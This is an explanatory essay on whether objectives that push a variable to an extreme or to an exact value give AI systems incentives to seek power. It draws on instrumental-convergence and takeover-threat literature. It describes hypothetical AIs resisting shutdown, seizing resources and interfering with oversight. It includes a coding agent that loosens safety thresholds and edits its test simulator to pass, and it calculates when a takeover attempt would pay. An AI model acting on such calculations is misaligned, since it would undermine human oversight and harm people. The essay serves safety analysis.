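# Whether objectives that push a variable to an extreme create incentives for AI power-seeking

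## What does it mean for an objective to create an incentive to seek power?

In AI safety research, power-seeking means behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps control over resources, infrastructure or people. Even an AI that does not want power for its own sake may do an ordinary job better if it controls its surroundings, including the people who could interrupt it. Since 2008, a number of researchers have argued that this is true of nearly every job a sufficiently capable system could be given. Others, including several philosophers, think the argument proves much less.

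Part of the disagreement is about how designers phrase the job. An order to make as many widgets as possible could go wrong because it has no natural stopping point. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2021 that even an order to make 15 widgets is unsafe, because in an uncertain world the AI can do better by making it more certain that there are 15. If he is right, a modest target is not enough by itself to make an order safe.

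### Drives and convergent goals

Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, "unless explicitly counteracted", tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot, and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, gives the reasoning in its simplest form. A robot that is switched off plays no chess. If the robot ranks futures by how much chess they contain, it ranks a future in which it is off near the bottom, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and a goal that mentions only chess gives no weight to whoever owned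 those things before. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the self-protection argument to a single conditional.

The conditional applies only to an AI that ranks outcomes consistently and acts on the ranking. Omohundro used an argument from economics to explain why we should expect such AIs. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and rivals can exploit these preferences to take their money. He argued that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults, and would end up behaving like a maximiser of one consistent objective. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same model of an agent in his proofs, but he calls it a substantive assumption and is sceptical that optimisation must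 produce such agents.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. Bostrom's thesis is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five:

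- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- better cognition
- better technology
- more resources

He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a very intelligent system might care only about calculating digits of pi.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He remarked that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for humans, but nobody has a drive to do it. He also noted that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks an easy way to expand or faces rivals of similar strength, limits that later summaries tend to omit.

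Tarsney points out that neither author relies much on the word "power". Later writers noticed that survival, resources, information and better cognition all let an agent do more, so they grouped them together as "power".

### The terms

An objective is the rule an agent uses to rank outcomes or plans. It may be a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, or a utility function, which assigns a number to each final outcome. A policy is a plan that specifies what the agent does in every situation it could face, including situations that never arise.

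Agents seldom know exactly what a policy will lead to, so the standard theory has them compare policies by expected value: multiply the score of each possible result by its probability, then add up the products. Take two widget factories. Factory A makes either 14 or 16 widgets a day, with equal chances. Factory B makes either 5 or 25, also with equal chances. The mean, which is the expected number of widgets, is 15 for both:

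A: ½ × 14 + ½ × 16 = 15

B: ½ × 5 + ½ × 25 = 15

The two factories differ in variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Factory A's output is 1 widget away from the mean of 15 every day, so its variance is 1² = 1. Factory B's output is 10 widgets away every day, so its variance is 10² = 100. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in widgets. It is 1 for A and 10 for B. An agent that scores one point per widget has no reason to prefer either factory, but an agent whose objective depends at all on spread does.

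Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one's goal turns out to be. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized a similar idea by averaging how well an agent could do from a given position over many possible goals. The concept is imprecise. Suppose one choice would give an AI a steelworks and another a television station. Each opens up options the other does not, and it is hard to say which gives more power without knowing what the power is for. Tarsney proves more generally that no measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. He expects the concept of power to predict more when some options offer absolute or near-absolute power.

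An objective creates an incentive to seek power when the agent scores better on that objective by gaining power than by not gaining it. This comparison between policies includes what the agent would give up to gain power and the risk of failure, so the same objective can create the incentive in one setting and not in another. Carlsmith observes that most people have no good reason to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the returns on the effort are too low, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, Bostrom describes an AI built to calculate digits of pi that behaves well as long as cooperating yields more digits than destroying humanity would.

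### Incentive, pursuit and harm

People who say that an AI "will seek power" may mean that power would help it achieve its objective, that it would try to gain power, or that people would suffer as a result. Each claim needs different evidence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the literature for shifting between these claims. He traces the problem to Bostrom's wording, which shifts within a single sentence from what would help with a goal to what agents are likely to do.

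Thorstad offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The example is a good one, but it doesn't distinguish lacking an incentive from having one and not acting on it. If his scruples are part of his objective, robbing the bank scores badly on that objective as a whole, so he has no incentive to do it in the sense defined above, even though the money would help with some of his goals. If the robbery scored best on his whole objective and he still didn't do it, perhaps because he never thought of it, he would have an incentive that he didn't act on.

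This affects which AIs the objection applies to. If an AI's entire objective is a count of widgets, nothing in that objective weighs against committing a robbery. Thorstad more or less grants this. He finds it easy to see how rewards could go badly wrong if designers had to hard-code them as simple instructions, but he doubts that advanced systems will get their goals that way. In support, he describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model can interpret a crude instruction sensibly, but it is weak evidence about how the model would act, since GPT-4o had no way to infect anyone and gave up nothing by refusing.

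Whether an agent acts on an incentive to seek power depends on further facts about the agent. Carlsmith argues that we should expect power-seeking by default when a system is planning towards a problematic objective in some circumstance, power would in fact promote that objective there, and the system's model of the world is good enough to reveal this. Any of these conditions can fail. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and plans cleverly to send electricity only to town A, against its designers' wishes, but never considers a plan that involves taking more control. Training might produce such a system, because trainers will penalise any attempt to gain power that they notice. Carlsmith suspects this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something that its own model of the world makes plain.

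Incentives to seek power also vary in strength. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint that treats the human ability to override an AI as an obstacle to the AI's plans, concedes that an argument that gives the direction of a pressure but not its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". This is a response to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argued that desires picked at random would only bias an agent's choices. Gallow did find biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices later. He found none towards survival, which is a problem for the chess robot example.

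Harm depends on how much power an agent seeks and the means it uses. Thorstad seeks resources in an ordinary sense when he hopes to receive his monthly salary. Fewer people rob banks, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would seek power to that last degree, and he thinks the leading arguments fall well short of showing this. Carlsmith agrees that some unintended power-seeking is fairly harmless, and borrows the example of a robot policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still follows instructions. An AI can also cause harm without seeking power. If the grid system blacks out town B during a storm, people there may die even though the system never tried to extend its control.

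Someone can accept that the incentive exists and still be unsure about the rest of the argument for catastrophe. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the claim that planning systems with bad objectives will tend to seek power, but in April 2021 he put the chance that this leads to existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. He raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent a year later. Tarsney also defends a version of the incentive claim, but says he is not sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because aligning AI systems may not be so hard.

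### The widget factory

Armstrong's *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* (2021) uses a simple agent to make the incentive easy to see. It starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising an objective that covers only some of the variables in a situation will often push the others, which people may care about, to extreme values. Armstrong thought this was fairly likely when the AI aims for an unusual result, but much less obvious when it aims for an ordinary one.

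To test this idea, Armstrong imagined an AI that makes widgets and can choose among five policies. The output figures below are illustrative, chosen to fit the targets he discusses (15 widgets, 20 to 30, and 10,000).

| Policy | What the AI does | Widgets made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds widgets the conventional way | 10 |
| 2 | Builds them efficiently | 15 |
| 3 | Introduces new ways of building them | 25 |
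| 4 | Dominates the world's widget industry | 10,000 |
| 5 | Takes over the world and turns it to widget production | 10³⁰ |

Policies 1 to 3 are ordinary policies, in which the AI does its job by more or less usual means and leaves other people in charge of their own affairs. Policy 5 is a controlling policy, in which the AI first gains control of resources and people and then does the job. Policy 4 could be either, depending on whether the AI wins its customers or coerces them.

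The AI in this set-up doesn't value power in itself. It ranks the five policies by their widgets alone, so it can favour policy 5 only because of the widget count. The question is whether that incentive depends on what the variable is or on what the AI has to do with it. If it depends on the variable, designers should look for harmless things to count. If it depends on the form of the instruction, replacing widgets with teacups changes nothing, while replacing "as many as possible" with "15" might change a great deal. Both could matter. For example, an AI that has to reduce the number of people able to switch it off is seeking power by the definition of its task, so a theory of convergent goals isn't needed to explain why.

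We can compare four kinds of order about w, the number of widgets. The AI may have to maximise w, or minimise it if, for example, w counts defects instead. It may have to hit an exact value, such as 15, which Armstrong expresses as the score −(w − 15)². This score is highest when w is 15 and falls as w moves away from 15 in either direction. The fourth kind of order concerns the spread of w, and its score depends on whether the variance is small, large or some stated size. Armstrong claims that an order to hit an exact value already contains an order about spread.

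## Why would maximising or minimising a quantity reward control?

Armstrong's rule of thumb in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* is that the more unusual the value an AI has to reach, the more it gains from strong control over the world. An unusual value is one that the variable wouldn't normally take. In Armstrong's own figures for the widget example, which differ from the illustrative ones in the earlier table, ordinary policies yield between 10 and 30 widgets and taking over the world yields 10⁶⁰. An AI told to make as many widgets as possible does far better under policy 5 than under any other. Even an AI with a fixed target of exactly 10,000 widgets benefits from more control, because policies 1 to 3 fall far short.

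Control is valuable to an agent when it can't easily bring a quantity to the desired value by ordinary means. Unusual values are often hard to reach, but not always. For example, it is very unusual for a factory to make no widgets for a whole year, but anyone who can cut the power can make that happen. Whether control is worth seeking depends on how well the agent can do by ordinary means compared with how well it could do with control, allowing for the chance that its attempt to gain control fails.

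### The variables an objective leaves out

An AI that pushes one variable to an extreme often drives others to extremes as well. Armstrong started from this observation, and Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The article *Edge instantiation* explains why the other variables go to extremes instead of drifting. Suppose a system has to maximise the number of smiles in the world. Its objective doesn't mention the size of a smile, but smaller smiles leave room for more of them, so the highest-scoring plan makes each one as small as possible. A system that had misunderstood the word "smile" might have produced any odd kind of smile, not necessarily a tiny one.

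Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this observation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. A robot changes the world to raise its own score, which depends on only some of those attributes. In their example, the designer of a website that recommends content values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The resource limit is that the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer scores the system on revenue and engagement alone.

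The starting figures below are illustrative, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designer gains, because revenue and engagement had been neglected. After the halfway point, each further gain in the system's score leaves the designer worse off. A designer who looked only at the first half would conclude that the objective was good.

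Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is about the last row. If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value. If diversity were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, put the freed resources into revenue and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled yet. Their second theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. Under that assumption, the robot eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

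The proofs assume that the person always prefers more of every attribute, that every attribute uses up some of the shared resources, and that the robot keeps going until it reaches the best score available. The second assumption is the most doubtful. If healthy workers make more widgets, an AI that maximises widgets has a reason to keep its workers healthy, at least until it can replace them. The theorem doesn't cover attributes that help each other in this way.

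The model also contains no struggle for power, because the robot can already move any resource it likes. To apply it to power-seeking, we have to count people's control over their own affairs among the omitted attributes. That seems reasonable when the AI could make widgets with land, electricity and machinery that people now control. One remedy in the paper is for a person to check on the robot regularly and give it a new objective each time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can then keep gaining, as long as the robot works efficiently and doesn't change the world too fast. They note that the robot must not interfere with this process, but a robot that cares only about its current objective has a reason to interfere.

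### Minimising is maximising with the sign changed

Minimising v and maximising −v are the same task, because the plan that gives the lowest value of v also gives the highest value of −v. Suppose a plant has 20 machines, each of which either has an accident this year or doesn't. An AI that minimises the number of machines with accidents ranks every plan exactly as an AI that maximises the number without them, so rewording the instruction from one to the other can't make the AI any safer.

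The bounds do make a difference. Widgets have no ceiling short of the limits of physics, while accidents can't fall below zero. Let O be the agent's score under the ordinary policy, C its score if it gains control and F its score if it tries and fails. If p is the chance of success, trying for control has the higher expected value when pC + (1 − p)F is greater than O. If C is greater than F, this rearranges to:

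p > (O − F) / (C − F)

In the first case, the ordinary policy yields 100 widgets, control yields a billion and a failed attempt yields none:

p > (100 − 0) / (1,000,000,000 − 0) = 1/10,000,000

In the second, ordinary running gives 10 accidents, control gives none and a failed attempt gives 20. Fewer accidents are better, so each counts as −1:

p > (−10 + 20) / (0 + 20) = 1/2

An AI that puts its chance of taking over at one in a million should try if it is maximising widgets, but not if it is minimising accidents. The difference comes from how much it could gain. Control multiplies the number of widgets by ten million, but it can prevent only 10 accidents, and a failed attempt causes 10 more. The result is the same if the AI instead maximises how many of the 20 machines have no accidents: the number is 10 under ordinary running, 20 with control and 0 after a failure, so the chance of success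 must again exceed one half to justify an attempt. Maximising a quantity with a ceiling therefore makes the AI as cautious as minimising one with a floor. The widget calculation also assumes that the billionth widget counts as much as the first, which isn't true for an agent that is risk-averse in resources.

A floor alone doesn't guarantee a high threshold, because the threshold also depends on how bad failure would be. If a failed attempt to take control led to 11 accidents instead of 20, the AI would need only a 1 in 11 chance of success. People have some influence over how many accidents follow a failed attempt, through what they do to an AI they catch trying.

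If an agent might cease to operate, it can also matter whether its rewards are positive or negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves and maximises its future reward. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and proves that the agent treats death like a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can change them, because the reward after death stays at zero.

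The result concerns only the reward that the agent itself receives, which stops when the agent is switched off, so penalties do not always make an AI easy to switch off. An AI that minimises the number of accidents in the world has the same reason to resist as a widget maximiser, because accidents would continue after it was switched off.

### Why a floor at zero may not be enough

Three things can restore the pressure to seek control, and the most obvious is time. Suppose the plant has 10 accidents a year under ordinary running and the AI cares equally about each of the next 1,000 years, for a total of 10,000 accidents. If a failed attempt at control causes 10 extra accidents once, the total after a failure is 10,010. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10/10,010, or about one in a thousand. The threshold is this low because the benefit of control lasts, while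 the harm from failure is temporary. If a failed attempt doubled the accident rate for good, the harm would grow along with the benefit and the threshold would stay at one half. The effect is also weaker for an agent that discounts the future steeply, because it gives little weight to most of those years.

A large total has the same effect within a single year. An AI responsible for 10,000 such plants faces 100,000 accidents. If control would prevent them all and a failed attempt to gain it would add only 10, a chance of success of about one in ten thousand is enough for the attempt to reduce the expected number of accidents.

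Rivals matter to an AI that minimises accidents even when there are currently none. A reader's comment on *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that another AI, a company or a state with different goals might take over the world, and that an AI that could itself take over would probably take this seriously. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone restarts a dangerous plant, the chance that it happens within a century is about 63 per cent. An AI that wants no accidents over that century therefore has a reason to make sure nobody can restart the plant.

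The commenter illustrates this with a button that gives absolute power to whoever presses it. He reports that most people say they wouldn't press it, but then he asks what they would do if Hitler were sitting at the same table. This is a good point, but it applies to almost any lasting goal, so it doesn't show that minimising is especially dangerous. The AI might also be able to stop its rivals without taking over, for example by helping people to guard the plant. If that worked nearly as well at much less risk, the AI would do better to choose it.

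### An agent that wants fewer resources

An agent that scores better by owning less seems unlikely to seek power. One test is StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players gather resources, spend them on buildings and fighting units, and try to destroy each other. Suppose a trainer scores an AI with a negative weight on the resources it holds at the end of the game, so that fewer is better. With the small stock that players normally start with, the AI can spend everything on a unit or two and stop. It gains nothing by attacking, since the opponent can't force resources on it, so two players with this objective would have no reason to fight.

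An AI whose only aim in a strategy game is to own nothing has little reason to seek control if it starts with almost no resources and nobody can interfere. If it starts with an enormous stock, spending it all takes time. More buildings let the AI spend faster, and an opponent who destroys them slows it down, so it may do best to take control by crippling the opponent before emptying its stores. The objective is the same in both games, so we can't infer much about whether an AI will seek control from the fact that it minimises resources unless we also know the game.

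The opposite mistake is to reward an agent slightly for resources it was only supposed to use, and this small error can do disproportionate damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach its designer's goal by passing through an intermediate state that is useful only as a means. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The faulty reward function is correct except that it gives M/20 for each step the agent spends in the intermediate state.

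Suppose M is 1,000 and each round of reaching the goal and starting again lasts 1,000 steps, with no other reward along the way. An agent that does its job averages 1 point per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state gets 50 per step, so a maximiser stays there permanently. If the intermediate state is control of a supply chain, the AI takes control and never makes widgets. Here the content of the objective is at fault, because it rewards control directly.

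### When the best score needs no control

Maximising doesn't reward control if the best possible score is easy to reach. An AI that has to score as high as it can on a ten-question arithmetic quiz gets 10 out of 10 by answering the questions, and taking over the world couldn't raise that score. In the formula above, C equals O, so the threshold is 1 and even a guaranteed takeover brings no gain. However, if the AI isn't certain to get all ten right by ordinary means, control could still be worth something.

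An objective about the agent's own actions can also remove the reward for control. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly, as when a system is trained to imitate people. If an AI is scored at each step on how closely it matches a careful human operator, seizing the power grid scores badly at that step, and its consequences can't make up the loss.

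This protection is easy to lose. If the AI adds up its matches over its whole existence, one bad act that lets it run for another century may gain it more matches than it loses. If the score is a rating that a person gives, the AI can gain by controlling the person. In both cases the designer meant to score conduct and ended up scoring an outcome. Scoring conduct also has a drawback. Marklund and colleagues point out that the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things that people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A designer can reward a cure without knowing how to find one, but nobody can supply the right actions to imitate.

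### How much would a designer have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed consequentialist objective will cause a catastrophe. In one of their examples, which involves minimising a quantity, an electricity company scores its coding agent on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how an AI can reduce outages without taking over anything, by weakening the safeguards that cause them.

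Their main theorem uses two benchmarks. The first is the best result available to a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a highly capable agent, which knows how the world works, maximises an objective containing no information about the designer's preferences. In the cases they have in mind, the second is far worse than the first. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

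The theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain if the agent is to stay above that threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might be; a is the highest such figure for any single outcome. The factor 1/a appears because describing one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it grows as the second benchmark approaches zero:

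D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

The threshold is t, and q is the second benchmark's average plus half its standard deviation. With t = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

The proof needs several conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world.
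- The agent knows the world and finds the policy that scores best on that objective.
- The designer's preferences carry no information about which outcomes are attainable.
- How good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is.

Human preferences clearly violate the last condition, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a limitation. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group are equally good and separate groups are unrelated. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now measures how easily the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that *a* can remain tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If groups were mixed, one attainable outcome in a group would be enough, and the designer would need to supply less.

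Their claim that the information needed is prohibitive also depends on numbers that aren't in the theorem. They estimate that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to write one down. A video may fill a terabyte, but if one video in a thousand were acceptable, about 10 bits would be enough to pick out an acceptable one. Half a gigabyte of information about human preferences is a lot, but it isn't obviously out of reach.

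A third theorem shows that limiting how hard the agent optimises can help. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of objective and limit beats the first benchmark, provided that the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The theorem establishes that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer keep updating the objective, but the theorems don't cover that remedy. They also note that developers often train a system and then freeze it, so that it isn't explicitly optimising an objective when people use it. They leave to future work whether such systems behave as if they were, so their statement that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development looks too strong.

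The theorem applies equally to maximising a quantity, minimising it and hitting an exact value, since each is a way of scoring outcomes. However, many different plans for filling an order for 15 widgets may get the same top score. The model breaks such ties using a fixed ranking of the plans' outcomes, regardless of how ordinary the plans are. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that breaks ties by choosing the most ordinary plan.

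## Does asking for an exact amount remove the incentive?

In the table of widget policies, building efficiently gives 15 widgets. If that figure were certain, an AI told to make exactly 15 couldn't improve its score by taking over the world. But deliveries arrive late, machines break and staff fall ill, so a factory that averages 15 widgets a day may make 12 one day and 18 the next. Armstrong argues that an AI with an exact target has a reason to get rid of this variation.

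### Splitting the score in two

Armstrong's score for an AI with a target of 15 is −(w − 15)². Multiplying out the square gives:

−(w − 15)² = −w² + 30w − 225

The AI doesn't know in advance what w will be, so it compares policies by their expected scores. Write m for the mean of w under a given policy, and E(w²) for the mean of w². Then:

expected score = −E(w²) + 30m − 225

The variance of w equals E(w²) − m², so we can replace E(w²) with the variance plus m²:

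expected score = −variance − m² + 30m − 225

expected score = −variance − (m − 15)²

The AI therefore loses points both for an average that is off target and for variation around that average. A factory that makes 12 widgets every day has no variance but misses the target by 3, so it scores −9. A factory that averages 15 with a standard deviation of 3 also scores −9, so the AI has no reason to prefer either one. An order that concerned only the average, such as "make the expected number of widgets 15", would not penalize the variance.

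An AI can usually correct the average by ordinary work. If the factory averages 13, the AI can run the machines longer. Variation is harder to remove, because much of it comes from things outside the factory, such as the power supply, the steel market and governments that change the rules. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Armstrong suggests that the AI would build excess capacity, take control of its supply chains and remove any humans who might get in the way. Few nations would tolerate an AI that limited their power like this, so he expects most humans would end up in the way.

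The steps on that list vary widely. Many firms keep a spare machine or a second supplier, and nobody calls that power-seeking. An AI would go from a spare machine to world domination only if each further cut in the variance were worth the resources it took, and the gains shrink quickly. Halving the standard deviation from 3 to 1.5 gains 6.75 points. Halving it again gains about 1.7 points, and the next halving gains about 0.4. Even perfect control can't gain more than 9 points, because the factory's variance was only 9 to begin with.

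This makes Armstrong's rule of thumb about unusual values less helpful. A variance close to zero would be highly unusual, as he says, but the AI gets no points for that. It gets at most 9 points, and whether that is a lot depends on what it has to risk to get them.

The square in the formula isn't essential. Armstrong notes that any function that rewards the AI for hitting 15 must peak there, so it has to bend downwards around 15, and this is what penalises spread. For a typical smooth function f, the score close to the peak is approximately:

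f(w) ≈ f(15) − k(w − 15)²

Here k is a positive number that is larger when the peak is sharper. The expected score near the peak is f(15) minus k times the same two penalties as before. A pointed function such as −|w − 15|, which takes off one point for each widget above or below 15, also penalises spread. Far from the peak, spread can instead raise the expected score. If the AI gets one point for exactly 15 widgets and nothing otherwise, a factory that reliably makes 10 never scores, and the AI would do better with erratic output that was sometimes 15.

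*Instrumental Divergence* also finds a preference for predictability that doesn't depend on having a target. Gallow picks desires at random, so each way the world could turn out gets its own random score. The expected score of an act with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, so it is usually near the middle. An act with a predictable result is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In his example with three acts, the most predictable has about a 38 per cent chance of being chosen and the least predictable about 29 per cent.

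This gives Armstrong less support than it seems to, because Gallow's measure covers everything that might happen, while Armstrong's covers only the number of widgets. An AI that took over the world might make widget production very steady but nearly everything else much harder to predict. Gallow points out that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its existence.

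### What would control be worth?

The threshold formula from the accident example also works for an exact target. Let the ordinary policy have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, so that it scores −9. With full control the AI cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 and scores −0.01. If it tries to take control and fails, people shut the factory, w is 0 and the score is −225. The chance of success, p, must then satisfy:

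p > (−9 + 225) / (−0.01 + 225) = 216 / 224.99 ≈ 0.96

With an exact target, the AI benefits from trying to take control only if its chance of success is above about 96 per cent. The widget maximiser in the earlier example needed a one in ten million chance, and the accident minimiser needed one in two. On these figures, an exact target makes the AI far more cautious than either but doesn't remove the incentive.

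The 4 per cent figure depends on how much the factory's output varies and how bad a failed attempt to take control would be. The next table shows the highest chance of failure at which an attempt is still worthwhile, first if failure leaves the factory making nothing, then if it leaves the factory making a steady 10 widgets.

| Ordinary standard deviation | Failure leaves 0 widgets | Failure leaves 10 widgets |
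|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 3 | 4% | 36% |
| 4 | 7% | 64% |

If a failed attempt changed nothing, so that the factory carried on as before, any chance of success at all would justify trying.

These figures compare a takeover with a factory that has done nothing to steady its output. A fairer comparison would allow the AI to buy a spare machine and sign up a second supplier. If those precautions cut the standard deviation from 3 to 0.5, the ordinary score rises from −9 to −0.25. Taking control could then gain only 0.24 points, and would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below about 0.1 per cent. Ordinary precautions therefore make a takeover less attractive, because they provide most of the gain without the risk.

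As with accidents, a long time span has the opposite effect if the damage from a failed attempt doesn't last. Suppose the AI has to make 15 widgets a year for a century, and a failed attempt to take control loses it one year's production but nothing afterwards. The totals are −900 for ordinary work, −1 for successful control and −1,116 after a failure. Trying to take control is now better than ordinary work if the chance of failure is below about 81 per cent. If people respond to a failed attempt by closing the factory for the whole century, the limit goes back to 4 per cent.

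### Accepting a range

A designer who doesn't need exactly 15 widgets could accept any number in a range. The simplest version gives the AI one point if the number falls inside the range and nothing otherwise. If ordinary output follows a normal distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, it lands within one standard deviation of the mean, between 12 and 18, about 68 per cent of the time. It lands within three standard deviations, between 6 and 24, about 99.7 per cent of the time.

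If the AI takes control and reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the number of widgets will practically always be in the range, whereas a failed attempt leaves 0 widgets, which is outside it. The AI therefore does better by trying to take control when the attempt is more likely to succeed than ordinary work is to land in the range. For a range of 12 to 18 widgets, the chance of failure has to be below 32 per cent, but for 6 to 24 it has to be below 0.3 per cent.

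The narrower range is worse than the squared score, under which the AI needed the chance of failure to be below 4 per cent. This is because all-or-nothing scoring gives 11 widgets and no widgets the same score. Ordinary work already misses the range almost a third of the time, and the AI loses no more points for a disaster than for one of those misses. A designer can fix this by penalising the AI for the squared distance outside the range, so that it loses 1 point for making 11 widgets and 144 for making none.

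| Accepted range | Ordinary work lands inside | Control pays below this chance of failure, all-or-nothing score | The same, squared penalty outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 18 | 68% | 32% | 0.9% |
| 9 to 21 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 6 to 24 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

The important factor is the width of the range relative to the natural spread. If the standard deviation were 6 instead of 3, ordinary work would land between 6 and 24 only about 87 per cent of the time, and under the all-or-nothing score the AI would accept a 13 per cent chance of failure.

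The normal distribution probably makes the wide range look safer than it is, because it gives almost no weight to a fire, a war or a long strike, any of which could stop production completely. If one of these closed the factory for one year in 50, ordinary work would land in the widest range about 97.7 per cent of the time, leaving the AI with a 2.3 per cent chance of failure instead of 0.3 per cent. Preventing wars and strikes also takes much more power than fixing machines. A wide range is also less useful to customers, since one who needs 15 widgets may get 6.

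### Counting the paperclips

An AI can be uncertain about whether it has already done its job, as well as about what will happen in the factory. Bostrom (2014) made a related argument in *Superintelligence* about a superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead so large that nobody can stop it. If its goal is to make at least a million paperclips, it should carry on after the millionth, because extra paperclips don't lower its score and it can never be completely certain that it has made enough.

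An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips would have a reason to stop making them at that number, but it could keep working to become more certain that it had succeeded. It could recount the paperclips and check that each one meets the specification. It could also build ever more computing hardware to help it think of mistakes it had overlooked. It might allow for a small chance that it had hallucinated the whole job. Bostrom concluded that the AI would quite possibly always expect to score better by continuing than by halting. He thought that accepting anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips would fail for the same reason, because the AI still couldn't be certain that the number was in the range.

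Some people find scenarios like this far-fetched, which is why Armstrong put the point in terms of variance, but the two arguments differ slightly. Counting paperclips doesn't change how many there are, so if the AI's score depends on the actual number, a recount is useful only if the AI can then add a missing paperclip or remove an extra one. Once a customer has driven off with the paperclips and the AI can't alter the order, it gains nothing by counting. Bostrom's AI always has a reason to check because it can always make corrections.

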